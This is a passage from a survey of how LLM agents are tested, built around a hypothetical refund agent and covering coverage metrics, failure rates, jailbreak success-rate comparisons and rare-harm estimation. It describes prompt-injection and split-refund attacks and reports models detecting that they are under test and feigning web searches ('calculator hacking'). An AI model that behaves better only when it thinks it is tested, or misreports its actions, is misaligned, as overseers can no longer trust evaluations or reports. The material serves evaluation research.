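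They added only 0.32% more coverage than the noise did, although the calculation just before that figure gives an average difference of 0.28 percentage points. Almost all of the increase came from adding new texts, whether or not the model got them wrong.

The average hides some variation. These are the increases in coverage for decoder-only models, in percentage points:

| Criterion | What counts as covered | Added by noise | Added by errors |
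|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | Neurons above the threshold | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| K-multisection, K = 100 | Intervals within each neuron's training range | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Neuron boundary | Values outside each neuron's training range | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong activation | Neurons above their training maximum | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causality-aware | Connections whose influence the tests can recover | 0.1 | 0.6 |

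For decoder-only models, in the first row, errors added more than twice as much coverage as noise. Current chat models also use this design, so this is the experiment's most favourable result for neuron coverage. But the corresponding increases were 2.4 and 2.6 points for encoder-only models and 2.8 and 3.0 for the combined design. Even a two-point difference is hard to use in practice, because a tester who sees coverage rise by four points cannot tell whether the new inputs caused errors or were just more varied than usual.

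Some criteria also behave in ways that would surprise a software tester. At a threshold of 0.25, the original texts already gave BERT 100% coverage, so more tests could not raise it. Adding erroneous texts lowered the score every time on NLC, a criterion that measures how neurons vary together, whereas adding a test can never lower line coverage. A modified version, NLC+, can give different scores for the same tests if their order changes.

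Neuron coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared a varied suite of 5,000 different texts with two repetitive suites, each made of many slight variations on a small sample. One repetitive suite was the same size as the varied one and the other was larger. A measure of variety should score the varied suite highest and the smaller repetitive suite lowest. Coverage produced this order in 26 of the 33 configurations, and in 18 of 22 further configurations on translation and summarisation.

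In a similar comparison, coverage should rise when a suite grows from 2,500 to 5,000 texts of one class, and be higher still for 5,000 texts split between two classes. Coverage followed this pattern in 30 of 33 configurations. It can therefore help distinguish these suites, but this ability is modest because a tester who knows the labels can tell that a suite contains only one class without measuring neuron activity.

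The last experiment used coverage to guide a search for errors. The program repeatedly altered 1,000 starting texts until it had produced 10,000 new ones. The guided version kept a text for further alteration if it increased coverage. Random alteration produced 1,589 texts that changed the model's answer, compared with 1,604 when the search used classic neuron coverage and 2,045 when it used three criteria together.

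The three criteria together found 29% more errors, which could be useful. But calculating the coverage took about 265 seconds here and over two hours on the text-generation tasks. Ren and colleagues give no running time for the random search, so it is unclear whether random alteration would have found as many errors in the same time.

The errors in these experiments are also rather mild for safety testing, mostly misspellings and substituted words that change a label. Ren and colleagues leave prompt injection to future work. In practice, neuron coverage also requires access to the model's activations, which a retailer that rents its model usually doesn't have.

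### Counting behaviours

If neurons are poor elements to count, testers could count what the agent does. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* notes that agent testing has no widely accepted standard for when a test suite is sufficient. Developers instead decide for each project, for example by sampling trajectories, grouping similar user queries or setting an acceptable failure rate. The article suggests measuring coverage of prompts and other inputs, patterns of tool use, trajectories, memory states and the ways agents delegate work. It doesn't define these measures precisely, but the refund agent shows how they might work and what could go wrong.

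To measure coverage of prompt embeddings, the retailer would start with its old chats. A program turns each customer message into a vector and groups nearby vectors into, say, 50 clusters. If the test messages fall into 30 of those clusters, coverage is 60%. If those 30 clusters contain 92% of real messages, the retailer could also report coverage as 92%. The second figure better describes ordinary use, while the first gives more weight to rare requests, which may include the dangerous ones.

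A customer who writes after 30 days and one who writes after 31 days will probably be put in the same cluster, although the correct decisions differ. Old chats may also contain no example of a new attack.

Task categories are easier to interpret because people choose them. The retailer might list five reasons for a return, four languages and three payment methods. Covering all combinations takes 60 tests, but covering every pair of values takes only 20. For example, a test of a damaged parcel in Spanish with a gift card covers three pairs at once. This method depends on the list, so if nobody thought of customers who send a gift to someone else, coverage can be 100% without any test of that situation.

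Tool paths most closely resemble branches. Suppose the agent has five tools: order lookup, policy lookup, refund, message and handover to an employee. There are 25 ordered pairs of consecutive calls, including repeated calls to the same tool. To cover them all, a tester has to try two refunds in a row. Two payments of $180 on the same order together exceed the $200 limit, so this test could expose the split-refund problem, provided that the oracle checks the total. Full branch coverage of the function above would not require this test.

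Longer paths soon become too numerous to test. With five tools, there are 625 sequences of four calls and almost ten million sequences of ten. Many of these make no sense, and the tester can't directly make the agent follow the rest because the model chooses the calls. Replacing the model with prepared replies makes a path reachable, but the test then covers only the surrounding code's behavior on that path.

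Trajectory coverage would count whole runs, including the agent's observations and the state of its memory. Two runs are almost never identical, so testers have to group them, perhaps by the tools used, the outcome and whether an error occurred. The number of groups depends on how finely testers sort the runs, so one tester may report 80% coverage and another 15% for the same tests. Testers who measure line coverage with the same tools will usually agree on the percentage, because the code determines the total number of lines.

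An agent's runs vary, so running a path once also gives less evidence than running a line of code once. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* says that any such coverage measure must account for this variation. For instance, a retailer could count a path as covered only after 20 runs, though choosing the number would take judgement.

The article proposes these measures as research directions and reports no experiment on whether test suites with higher scores find more failures. Neuron coverage also seemed plausible when researchers introduced it, so the new measures need the kind of comparison with noise that Ren and colleagues ran.

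### Threats and effort

Safety evaluators often organise their tests around harms instead of parts of the system. They start from a list of threats, such as NIST's classes of attack or the dangerous capabilities in the Singapore Consensus, and decide how much effort to put into each. For the refund agent, the list might include a customer who lies about a delivery date, an instruction hidden in a return form, a request for another customer's address, and poisoned training data. The evaluators might run 500 simulated conversations on the first, give two experienced testers three days for the second, and leave the last untested.

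A percentage would hide most of this. The retailer could say that it tested three of its four threats, or 75%, but the reader would still need to know how hard the testers tried. No amount of testing covers a threat the way a single test can cover a branch of code, because the next attacker may be more skilled or try more often. Finding no successful attack in 20 minutes means much less than finding none in three weeks. Published evaluations therefore tend to state the effort, such as the number of runs per case or the number of tries an attacker gets.

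However, effort has no common unit. Three days of an expert's work and 10,000 automated prompts may find different weaknesses, and there is no agreed rate for converting one into the other. Neither threat lists nor code coverage can count what their authors left out, but they miss different things. A threat list may omit the harm from split refunds, which a tester covering the tool paths may find by accident. Full coverage of those paths can still miss a persuasive lie, because the agent may make the same calls for an honest customer and a dishonest one.

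*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* comes close to joining the two approaches. Besides counting tests, it traces eight "risk chains" through the repositories of 157 agent projects, each a route from something ordinary to a sensitive action or asset. In 131 projects, for instance, an action chosen by the model could reach a process on the host computer. In 45, untrusted material such as a web page could influence a later action.

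The researchers recommend that every chain have a named trigger, a protected asset, a required control and a test that fails if someone removes the control. A team could then measure threat coverage by counting the chains that have such a test. For attacks through untrusted material, 97.8% of the affected projects had no matching adversarial test. One of them, AgentGPT, inserts text from outside sources into its summarisation prompts, but its repository has no test of what happens if that text contains instructions.

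The chains are candidates for review, not confirmed vulnerabilities. The researchers developed their categories during the work and settled unclear cases by discussion, but did not measure how often their independent judgments agreed, so the exact counts are less reliable than the overall pattern.

### Where developers put their tests

Counting developers' tests shows which parts of an agent they chose to test, while coverage measures how much of the code those tests reach. Hasan and colleagues counted tests for agents written in Python, collecting 15,964 test functions from 39 frameworks for building agents and 110,891 from 439 applications. They then sorted samples of 377 framework tests and 382 application tests by hand according to the part under test.

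Tools, parsers, databases and similar resources received 29.7% of the tests in frameworks and 39.2% in applications. The language model received 4.8% (18 test functions) in frameworks and 5.0% (19) in applications. Prompts appeared in about 1% of tests. With samples of this size, the true share for the model could be about two percentage points higher or lower, still far below the share for tools and similar resources. The shares by lines of test code were similar.

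The abstract's figure of over 70% for tools and workflows seems too high for frameworks. The four most tested components, which include outputs, logs and safeguards such as timeouts as well as tools and workflows, make up only 65% of the tests in frameworks, compared with 75.6% in applications.

Developers have also kept most of their old methods. Around a quarter of the tests ran the same check on many inputs, compared with 9% in earlier research on conventional software. Tests that used the DeepEval library to have a language model act as a judge made up 1.1% of the application tests and none of the framework tests.

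The number of tests doesn't show how much code they reach. Xiong and colleagues measured this in ten popular agents, particularly in harness code that depends on the model's output. In the refund agent, this would include the code that reads the model's request for a payment, checks the amount, calls the payment tool and puts the result back into the conversation. Such code made up 22% of lines on average but 32% of branches, because much of it selects the next step based on what the model wrote.

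The table shows how well existing tests exercised this code in six of the agents, with the average for all ten.

| Agent | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 92.8% | 83.1% | 70.9% |
| Roo Code | 68.1% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| OpenClaw | 56.7% | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Aider | 53.9% | 48.9% | 35.1% |
| Browser Use | 28.3% | 25.5% | 25.2% |
| RD-Agent | 5.4% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
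| Average of ten | 44.3% | 41.2% | 33.6% |

OpenClaw and Aider have similar line coverage, but OpenClaw's tests kill 50% more mutants. As with other software, tests can run a line of an agent's code without detecting a fault in it. Across the ten agents, about 38% of the mutants were in code that no test ran, and about 26% were in code that tests ran without detecting the change.

Much of the shortfall reflects a general lack of tests. Whole projects averaged 49.5% line coverage, only five points higher than their model-dependent code, and 36.8% branch coverage, which was lower than for that code. The averages therefore do not show that developers avoid testing model-dependent code in particular.

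Xiong and colleagues sampled 700 decision points in the model-dependent code and found that tests reached every outcome at 26% of them and no outcome at 50%. Tests reached every outcome for 38% of decisions about tool calls, 18% of those about error recovery and 14% of those about coordinating the agent's steps. A tool call has a fixed format that a tester can easily vary, while error recovery depends on what has already happened in the run. The gap in error recovery matters because recovery code determines, for instance, whether the refund agent sends a payment again after the first attempt has timed out.

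Kimi Code shows that high coverage is possible. All ten projects replace the model with prepared replies in many tests, but Kimi Code's developers also built reusable test components. These produce valid model responses, simulate whole exchanges and imitate the services the agent calls. A developer can test an unusual response by changing one detail and leaving the rest valid. OpenClaw's tests also contain many stand-ins, but they are less organised, so developers have to set up more of each test by hand.

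Xiong and colleagues' test generator, HarnessTester, automates some of this work. It has a language model write tests for code that the existing tests miss, and instructs the model to respect the agent's contracts, such as the rule that a tool's result must refer to the call that produced it. The model can request the definition of a valid "Action" object from the agent's source code. HarnessTester then runs further rounds on the code that remains uncovered.

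HarnessTester increased line coverage of the model-dependent code by 76% more on average than the best general-purpose test generator for each agent, and increased the mutation score by 70% more. It found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the agents, of which the developers had confirmed 69 by the time the researchers submitted the paper. In a separate trial on 250 past bugs in the agents, its tests detected 43, while those of the best existing generator detected 2.

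The evidence that coverage is useful in practice is therefore much stronger for harness code than for neurons. But HarnessTester still missed 207 of the 250 past bugs. Its advantage over the other generators may also come partly from the contracts, which they did not have, rather than from aiming at coverage.

### Neglect or division of labour

The model's 5% share of testing effort could mean that developers neglect the least predictable part of their agents. Hasan and colleagues lean towards this reading. They contrast the 5% with the 24 to 30% spent on testing the model in conventional machine-learning projects, and call the lack of prompt tests a blind spot.

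The low share could also reflect a sensible division of labour. Developers of conventional machine-learning projects have usually trained the model themselves, so testing it is their job. Developers of agents often rent a model that its supplier and many outside researchers have already tested on benchmarks. They can't repair the model's weights if they find a fault in its reasoning, but they can repair a parser, and a test of the parser gives the same result every time. Hasan and colleagues similarly suggest that developers prefer to test what they can control and observe. They also cite a cost of nearly $79 per 1,000 evaluations when a top reasoning model is used as the judge, which is a lot for tests that run after every code change.

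The counting method favours the first reading. Hasan and colleagues included only functions whose names begin with "test_", in files with the same prefix, so they would usually have missed a script that runs the whole agent on 200 tasks and prints a success rate. The study of 157 projects searched more widely and found some kind of evaluation in half of them.

Some testing is done by hand and leaves no test files, so a count of test functions can miss effort spent on the model's behaviour. *Testing the Untestable?* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025) analysed 99 reports by students who had built LLM applications in teams for a university course. The most common approach among these students, who may not work as professionals do, was to try out the application by hand with particular goals in mind, such as varying the prompts or looking for edge cases.

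The 5% is therefore weak evidence that nobody tests the models. The 1% for prompts is harder to explain by supplier testing, because a supplier has no access to the retailer's instructions. That 1% is an underestimate, since evaluating the whole agent would exercise its prompts indirectly, but half of the 157 projects had no visible evaluation of that kind.

The same applies to the code that handles the model's output. This is ordinary code that belongs to the agent's developers, and they can test it with prepared replies, but on average their tests run less than half of it. Public benchmarks do not reliably fill this gap, since a model's score in one harness may not hold in another. For these two parts, neglect is the better explanation, at least in open-source projects. Companies with closed products may test more, but their coverage can't be measured this way because their repositories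 are private.

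## Failure rates, repeated attempts and rare harms

Coverage measures what a test suite exercises, not how often the refund agent fails. Testers usually report results as a percentage, but 90% could mean at least three things. The agent may handle 90% of ordinary requests correctly. It may succeed on all eight tries at 90% of its test tasks. Or an attacker with 100 tries may get the agent to make 90% of the forbidden payments on a list. These three figures can differ greatly for the same agent.

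### Average success in ordinary use

An average needs a population, and for software in use the population is the operational profile, the distribution of inputs and situations that the system meets. If P(x) is the share of requests of kind x, and F(x) is the chance that the agent fails on such a request, then

failure rate = Σ P(x) · F(x), summed over all kinds of request.

Suppose the refund agent fails on 1% of timely requests, 5% of late ones and 20% of disputes about damage. In an ordinary month these make up 80%, 15% and 5% of requests, so the agent fails 2.55% of the time. In January, when people return presents, the shares are 50%, 40% and 10%, and the failure rate rises to 4.5% even though the agent has not changed.

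Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, concludes that a reliability figure means little unless the users and conditions of use are specified. In one of Zhao's examples, from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading tasks and 55.2% on another. Changing only the assumed mix of the two substantially changed its estimated reliability.

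Zhao also separates debug testing, which looks for failures so that developers can repair their causes, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often the system will fail in use. In a classic study of nine large IBM products, Adams found that about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once every 5,000 years of use. Repairing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. A count of bugs, or of successful red-team attacks, is therefore poor evidence about a failure rate.

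The retailer can estimate its profile from old chats, but rare kinds of request make the estimate uncertain. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) therefore uses a range of profiles instead of one. If m of M logged requests are of a given kind, the method puts that kind's share between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight given to ignorance. With s = 2, one damage dispute in 50 chats gives a share between 1.9% and 5.8%.

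OpenAI has tested this approach on its own products. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. They used a grading model to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, then compared these predictions with the rates after release. Where a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. A test made of prompts that had caused trouble before was right 54% of the time on the same categories. Those prompts were also real but were not a representative sample, so the result supports the distinction between debug and acceptance testing.

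For GPT-5.4, the simulation's predicted rates were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The simulation's worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software environments, not from changes in what users asked.

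### Success in every one of k tries

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each of k independent tries, it succeeds on all of them with probability pᵏ. At 90% per try, an agent succeeds on all of eight tries about 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

Differences in difficulty between tasks raise this figure above 43%, as they do with the steps of a long run. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth succeeds in all eight tries on 90% of its tasks. Testers therefore have to run each task repeatedly to find out where between 43% and 90% an agent falls.

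The chance that all k tries succeed is written passᵏ, and the chance that at least one succeeds is written pass@k. The two are easy to confuse, but pass@k rises as k increases, while passᵏ falls. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) traces passᵏ to τ-bench. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single tries at τ-bench's retail tasks, but it succeeded in all eight tries on only 25% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard, it would have done so on about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have been quite reliable on some tasks and rarely succeeded on others.

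With n trials and c successes on a task, the usual estimate of passᵏ is the number of ways to choose k successes divided by the number of ways to choose k trials:

passᵏ ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k).

*AgentWorld* (2026) gives an example in which 8 successes in 10 trials yield a pass⁸ estimate of 1/45, or 2.2%. It interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but if the true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The formula is correct on average over many tasks or repetitions. For a single task, the estimate jumps from 2.2% at 8 successes to 20% at 9 and 100% at 10, so one task's value is unreliable on its own.

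Whether the retailer should care about passᵏ depends on how people use the agent. If 10,000 customers each make one request, the average success rate gives the expected number of failed requests. If the agent has to reconcile the day's refunds every night, and one error makes the month's accounts wrong, the chance of 30 successes in a row matters more.

### Four dimensions of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure reliability on four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, rather than by repeated success alone.

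| Dimension | What the researchers measure | How they compute the score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions and use similar resources | Average of three scores; the outcome score is the mean of (2p − 1)², where p is a task's success rate |
| Robustness | Accuracy with tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions | Accuracy under each change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1, then averaged |
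| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence c matches the outcome y (1 for success, 0 for failure) | 1 minus the mean of (c − y)² |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a constraint, and how badly | 1 minus the violation rate times the average severity of violations |

An agent that succeeds in four of five runs gets an outcome score of (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 on that task. An agent that fails all five runs gets 1, because it is perfectly consistent. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, but not safety.

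The researchers tested 15 models released over about two years, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench whose grading other researchers had checked. Each agent ran every task five times under normal conditions and then again with reworded instructions, altered interfaces and injected faults.

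Accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most agents coped well with tool faults, but many still did worse when the instructions were reworded. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual success rate, improved noticeably, but on GAIA confidence did not become a better guide to which tasks had failed. Recent models broke fewer safety constraints, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

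The metrics that Rabanser and colleagues describe as independent of accuracy are only partly independent of it. An agent that succeeds on half its tasks and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.75 for predictability. An equally well-calibrated agent that succeeds on 99% of its tasks and always states 99% confidence scores 0.99. Outcome consistency also has to approach 1 as success on every task approaches 100%. The finding of slow progress therefore applies to agents that still fail fairly often. It also comes from a single harness per benchmark, and 26 tasks is a small sample.

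Results from newer models are mixed. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.9% of the tasks, but its estimated rate of succeeding all 20 times was 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success, at 58.3%, but second on succeeding all 20 times, at 46.9%. Its second rate was about four-fifths of its first, so current agents are not all highly inconsistent. On the coding tasks of *SWE Atlas* (2026), by contrast, scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed in all three tries rather than any one of them.

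Agents' stated confidence remains unreliable. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied some of the same metrics to five coding agents, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, on CORE-Bench. The agents passed 93% of runs but stated an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing. A retailer could not use such confidence scores to decide which refunds to send to an employee.

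### An attacker needs only one success

If each attempt at an attack succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker who makes N attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. When p is 1%, 100 attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. An agent that resists 99% of attacks may therefore be easy to break for anyone who can automate the attempts.

As with passᵏ, the formula goes wrong if goals differ in difficulty. If the attacker can always achieve one goal in 100 and never the other 99, the average is still 1% per try, but 100 tries at each goal also achieve only 1% of them. Real attacks fall between these extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the success chances of different goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of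 curves between 0 and 1. For large numbers of tries, the share of goals that survive then shrinks as a power of N:

share achieved in N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − share achieved in n tries) · (n/N)^α,

where α comes from fitting the curve to n tries per goal. If an attacker achieves 60% of goals in 100 tries and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 84%. Treating all goals as equally hard would give over 99.9%.

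In their experiments, forecasts of the results of 1,000 tries, based on 100 tries, were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The experiments also showed that one attack method could be weaker than another on a single try but stronger after 15, so a ranking at one try may not hold for a persistent attacker. The forecast assumes that tries are independent and that the attacker's method stays the same, so people who learn from each refusal could succeed more often than it predicts.

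### When two attack success rates can be compared

An attack success rate can be a share of single attempts, as in *HarnessRisk*, or a share of the attacker's goals. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of these rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them. They require a comparison to have conceptual coherence, meaning that the quantities behind the two rates are worth comparing, and measurement validity, meaning that each rate measures its quantity. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would violate the first condition, however many patients it enrolled.

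They find this mistake in a comparison of two jailbreak methods that reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the method with the higher rate, the evaluators sampled 392 replies per goal across 49 model settings and kept the most promising one. For the other, they sampled one reply. If a single reply has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 succeeds 98% of the time, so the extra tries alone could produce such a gap. Giving both methods the same number of tries would be fairer.

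Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well repeating a request works without a jailbreak. An earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods allowed each method about 50 tries but gave the unmodified requests only one. On Llama 2 7B, the unmodified requests succeeded 31% of the time and the best jailbreak 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each unmodified request at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. They used a different judge, so the 83% and 88% figures are not strictly comparable, but many of the jailbreaks had scored below 60% on this model.

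A measurement can be invalid because some of the requests it uses are not clearly harmful. The same earlier evaluation counted a request for tips on using adult dating apps as harmful. It also included ten requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such a list partly reflects how many harmless questions it contains.

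The judge can also make two equally safe systems appear to differ. Suppose half of the attacks on each system truly succeed, and the judge labels 80% of the replies from each correctly. On system A, it labels 76% of the successful attacks and 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On system B, it labels 90% of the successful attacks and 30% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. Correcting for this requires measuring the judge's error rates separately for each system.

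Testers can address this by writing down a threat model before testing that defines success, the distribution of goals, and the attacker's resources and number of tries. A threat model serves much the same purpose for attacks as an operational profile does for ordinary use. Chouldechova and colleagues do not call for one in all red teaming. A tester who wants to show that the refund agent can leak an address needs only one example and does not have to estimate a rate.

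### What a clean test shows

Suppose the retailer runs 300 independent conversations and finds no forbidden refund. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Over a million conversations, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures. The test result is consistent with that many failures, but also with none.

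After n runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. To show with the same confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million, the retailer needs about three million runs without a failure.

In Zhao's example of using such a bound as a requirement, a company accepts a customer-support model for billing disputes only if the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious failures, those rated 3 or higher for severity, is below 2.5% per conversation. The model can meet this requirement with no serious failures in 119 conversations, or with one in 188. The requirement also specifies the customers, the version of the service and how long the verdict stays valid.

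The bound assumes that the runs are independent, follow the operational profile and all use the same version, and that the judge misses no failures. If the 300 conversations are 30 scenarios with ten variations each, and outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 55 independent runs, and the bound rises to over 5%. If the judge misses half of all violations, the bound for independent runs doubles to 2%.

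Attackers violate the assumption about the profile. Suppose one wording in 100,000 makes the agent pay anybody. The 300 ordinary conversations will almost certainly miss it, and honest customers will seldom use it, but an attacker who finds it will use it every time. A clean test on ordinary traffic therefore gives no upper bound on what an attacker could achieve.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues had a model sort records of GPT-5.2's work into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each kind of conventional evaluation as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, running more conversations that it can recognise as tests makes the estimated failure rate more precise without correcting the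 error.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Three million test conversations are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from fewer runs. One way is to make the failures more common and then correct for having done so. In importance sampling, testers draw replies from a proposal model Q that misbehaves more often than the target model P, and weight each harmful reply x by P(x)/Q(x), its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal. The average over all n replies estimates the target's true rate:

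rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ P(x)/Q(x), summed over the harmful replies.

Suppose the refund model approves a forbidden refund once in 10,000 tries, and an altered version does so one time in five. Of 500 replies from the altered version, about 100 are violations, with an average weight of 1/2,000. Their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by the 500 replies gives an estimated failure rate of one in 10,000 for the original model. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would most likely have contained no violations.

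In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) build the altered version by shifting the model's internal activations in a direction associated with harmful replies. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They also show that testing each request only once can miss harmful behaviour. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, using its most likely words, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them, but with 10,000 samples per request it gave at least one harmful reply to 74%.

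Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated chance of a harmful reply. For one request, the chance was about one in 7 million, but for the worst of 25 innocent rewordings it was about one in 700. An accurate estimate for one wording therefore doesn't reliably predict how often users will get harmful replies.

The method needs a reliable judge and access to the model's weights. The altered version must also be able to fail in every way the original can. If the original has a rare failure that the altered version almost never produces, the sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. Angell and colleagues tested small models on single requests, not agents in long conversations.

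In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate instead. They measure each test request's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and study how the highest values grow with the number of requests. In their fit, each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability by a constant factor. If the worst request in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by a third again for each further tenfold increase gives forecasts of about 0.2% for 10,000 requests and 1.7% for 100,000.

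When 900 test requests were used to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information fell within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough for a warning but too rough for a precise threshold. The method relies on the ten highest values in the test set, so one unusual request can shift the forecast. It also assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, an assumption that fails if attackers adapt.

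For still rarer events, testers can use multilevel splitting, which breaks one improbable step into several more likely ones. A probability of 10⁻⁸ is the product of eight probabilities of 10%, so a program can find the tenth of cases closest to failure, generate more cases like them, and repeat. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used this method to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ in transformers with one, two and four layers. The event was the model choosing a particular word or word fragment next, which is much easier to define than a harmful act.

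They warn that some methods that search for triggering inputs find none and return an estimate of zero. Their method was often the most accurate when the score penalized overestimates and underestimates equally. An older method, which tended to overestimate, could do better when the score penalized underestimates more. A retailer worried about emptied accounts might reasonably prefer the older method, while one that has to investigate every alarm might not.

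All these methods estimate the rate of a failure that has already been defined. Williams and colleagues also looked for unknown kinds of misbehaviour in their simulated conversations, but they point out that a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing at least one is under 10%.

### Severity and a single risk figure

A failure rate counts a rude refusal and a leaked address equally unless testers grade failures by severity. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) at least separates unsafe failures from harmless ones. On 165 tasks with safety checks, Gemini 3.8 Flash fully succeeded on 120 and passed the safety checks on 152, so 13 of its 45 failures failed a safety check.

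The usual way to combine frequency and severity is to multiply them:

risk = probability of a violation × average severity of a violation.

Rabanser and colleagues use this for their safety score, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. The weights largely determine the result. An agent with minor violations in 4% of runs gets the same score, 0.99, as one with grave violations in 1%. Under these weights, a leaked customer file counts as only four times as bad as a trivial slip, which few retailers would accept.

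Measuring severity in money avoids arbitrary weights but doesn't solve the harder problem of measuring rare, expensive failures. Suppose agent A wrongly pays $180 in 1% of conversations, and agent B wrongly pays $18,000 in one conversation out of 10,000. Both lose $1.80 per conversation on average. A test of 300 conversations has a 95% chance of catching at least one of agent A's wrong payments but only a 3% chance of catching one of agent B's, so most such tests would measure agent B's risk as zero. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, observe that agents' failures often follow this pattern, with many harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. The average severity then depends mostly on failures that the test is unlikely to include.

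Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could have an excellent average, so they treat safety as a separate constraint. This seems right when a harm is irreversible or too rare to measure. For frequent, repairable errors, such as small overpayments, an expected cost in dollars is a good summary, and the retailer needs that figure to decide whether the agent is worth running.

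Worst-case results under attack are harder to include in such a figure. An attack success rate becomes an expected loss only if the retailer also knows how many attackers will come and how often each will try. With 50 attackers, 100 independent tries each and a 1% chance per try, about 32 attackers will succeed. If each successful attacker takes $200, the loss is about $6,300. But the number of attackers also depends on the outcome, because people share tricks that work. A thousand others may copy the first success within a week.

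The retailer can avoid some of this uncertainty by limiting severity directly. If the payment tool caps total payments on each order at $200 unless an employee approves more, the most an attacker can take per order no longer depends on how often attacks succeed. No similar cap exists for a leaked address, so the retailer still needs to know both how often leaks occur in ordinary use and the attack success rate at a stated number of tries.

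## Regression testing when models, prompts and data change

A failure rate describes one version of the refund agent. If the retailer measures it in March, then switches to a newer model or adds a sentence to the instructions in April, the March figure may no longer hold. Programmers have long had the same problem with ordinary code, and they handle it with regression tests, which repeat earlier tests after a change to check whether anything that worked has become worse.

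### Continuous integration and the changes it misses

In continuous integration (CI), programmers merge their changes into a shared copy of the code, often several times a day, and a server builds the program and runs the tests each time. The tests that the program already passes make up the regression suite. When a programmer fixes a bug in how a function handles 29 February, she adds a test for that date to the suite in case a later change brings the bug back. If a test passed an hour ago and fails now, the latest change probably caused the failure.

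An AI system can change without any edit to its code, so the CI server may have no reason to run the tests.

| What changes | Example in the refund agent | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | A new model answers under the old name | Supplier |
| Prompt | Somebody adds "Keep replies under 50 words" | Retailer's product team |
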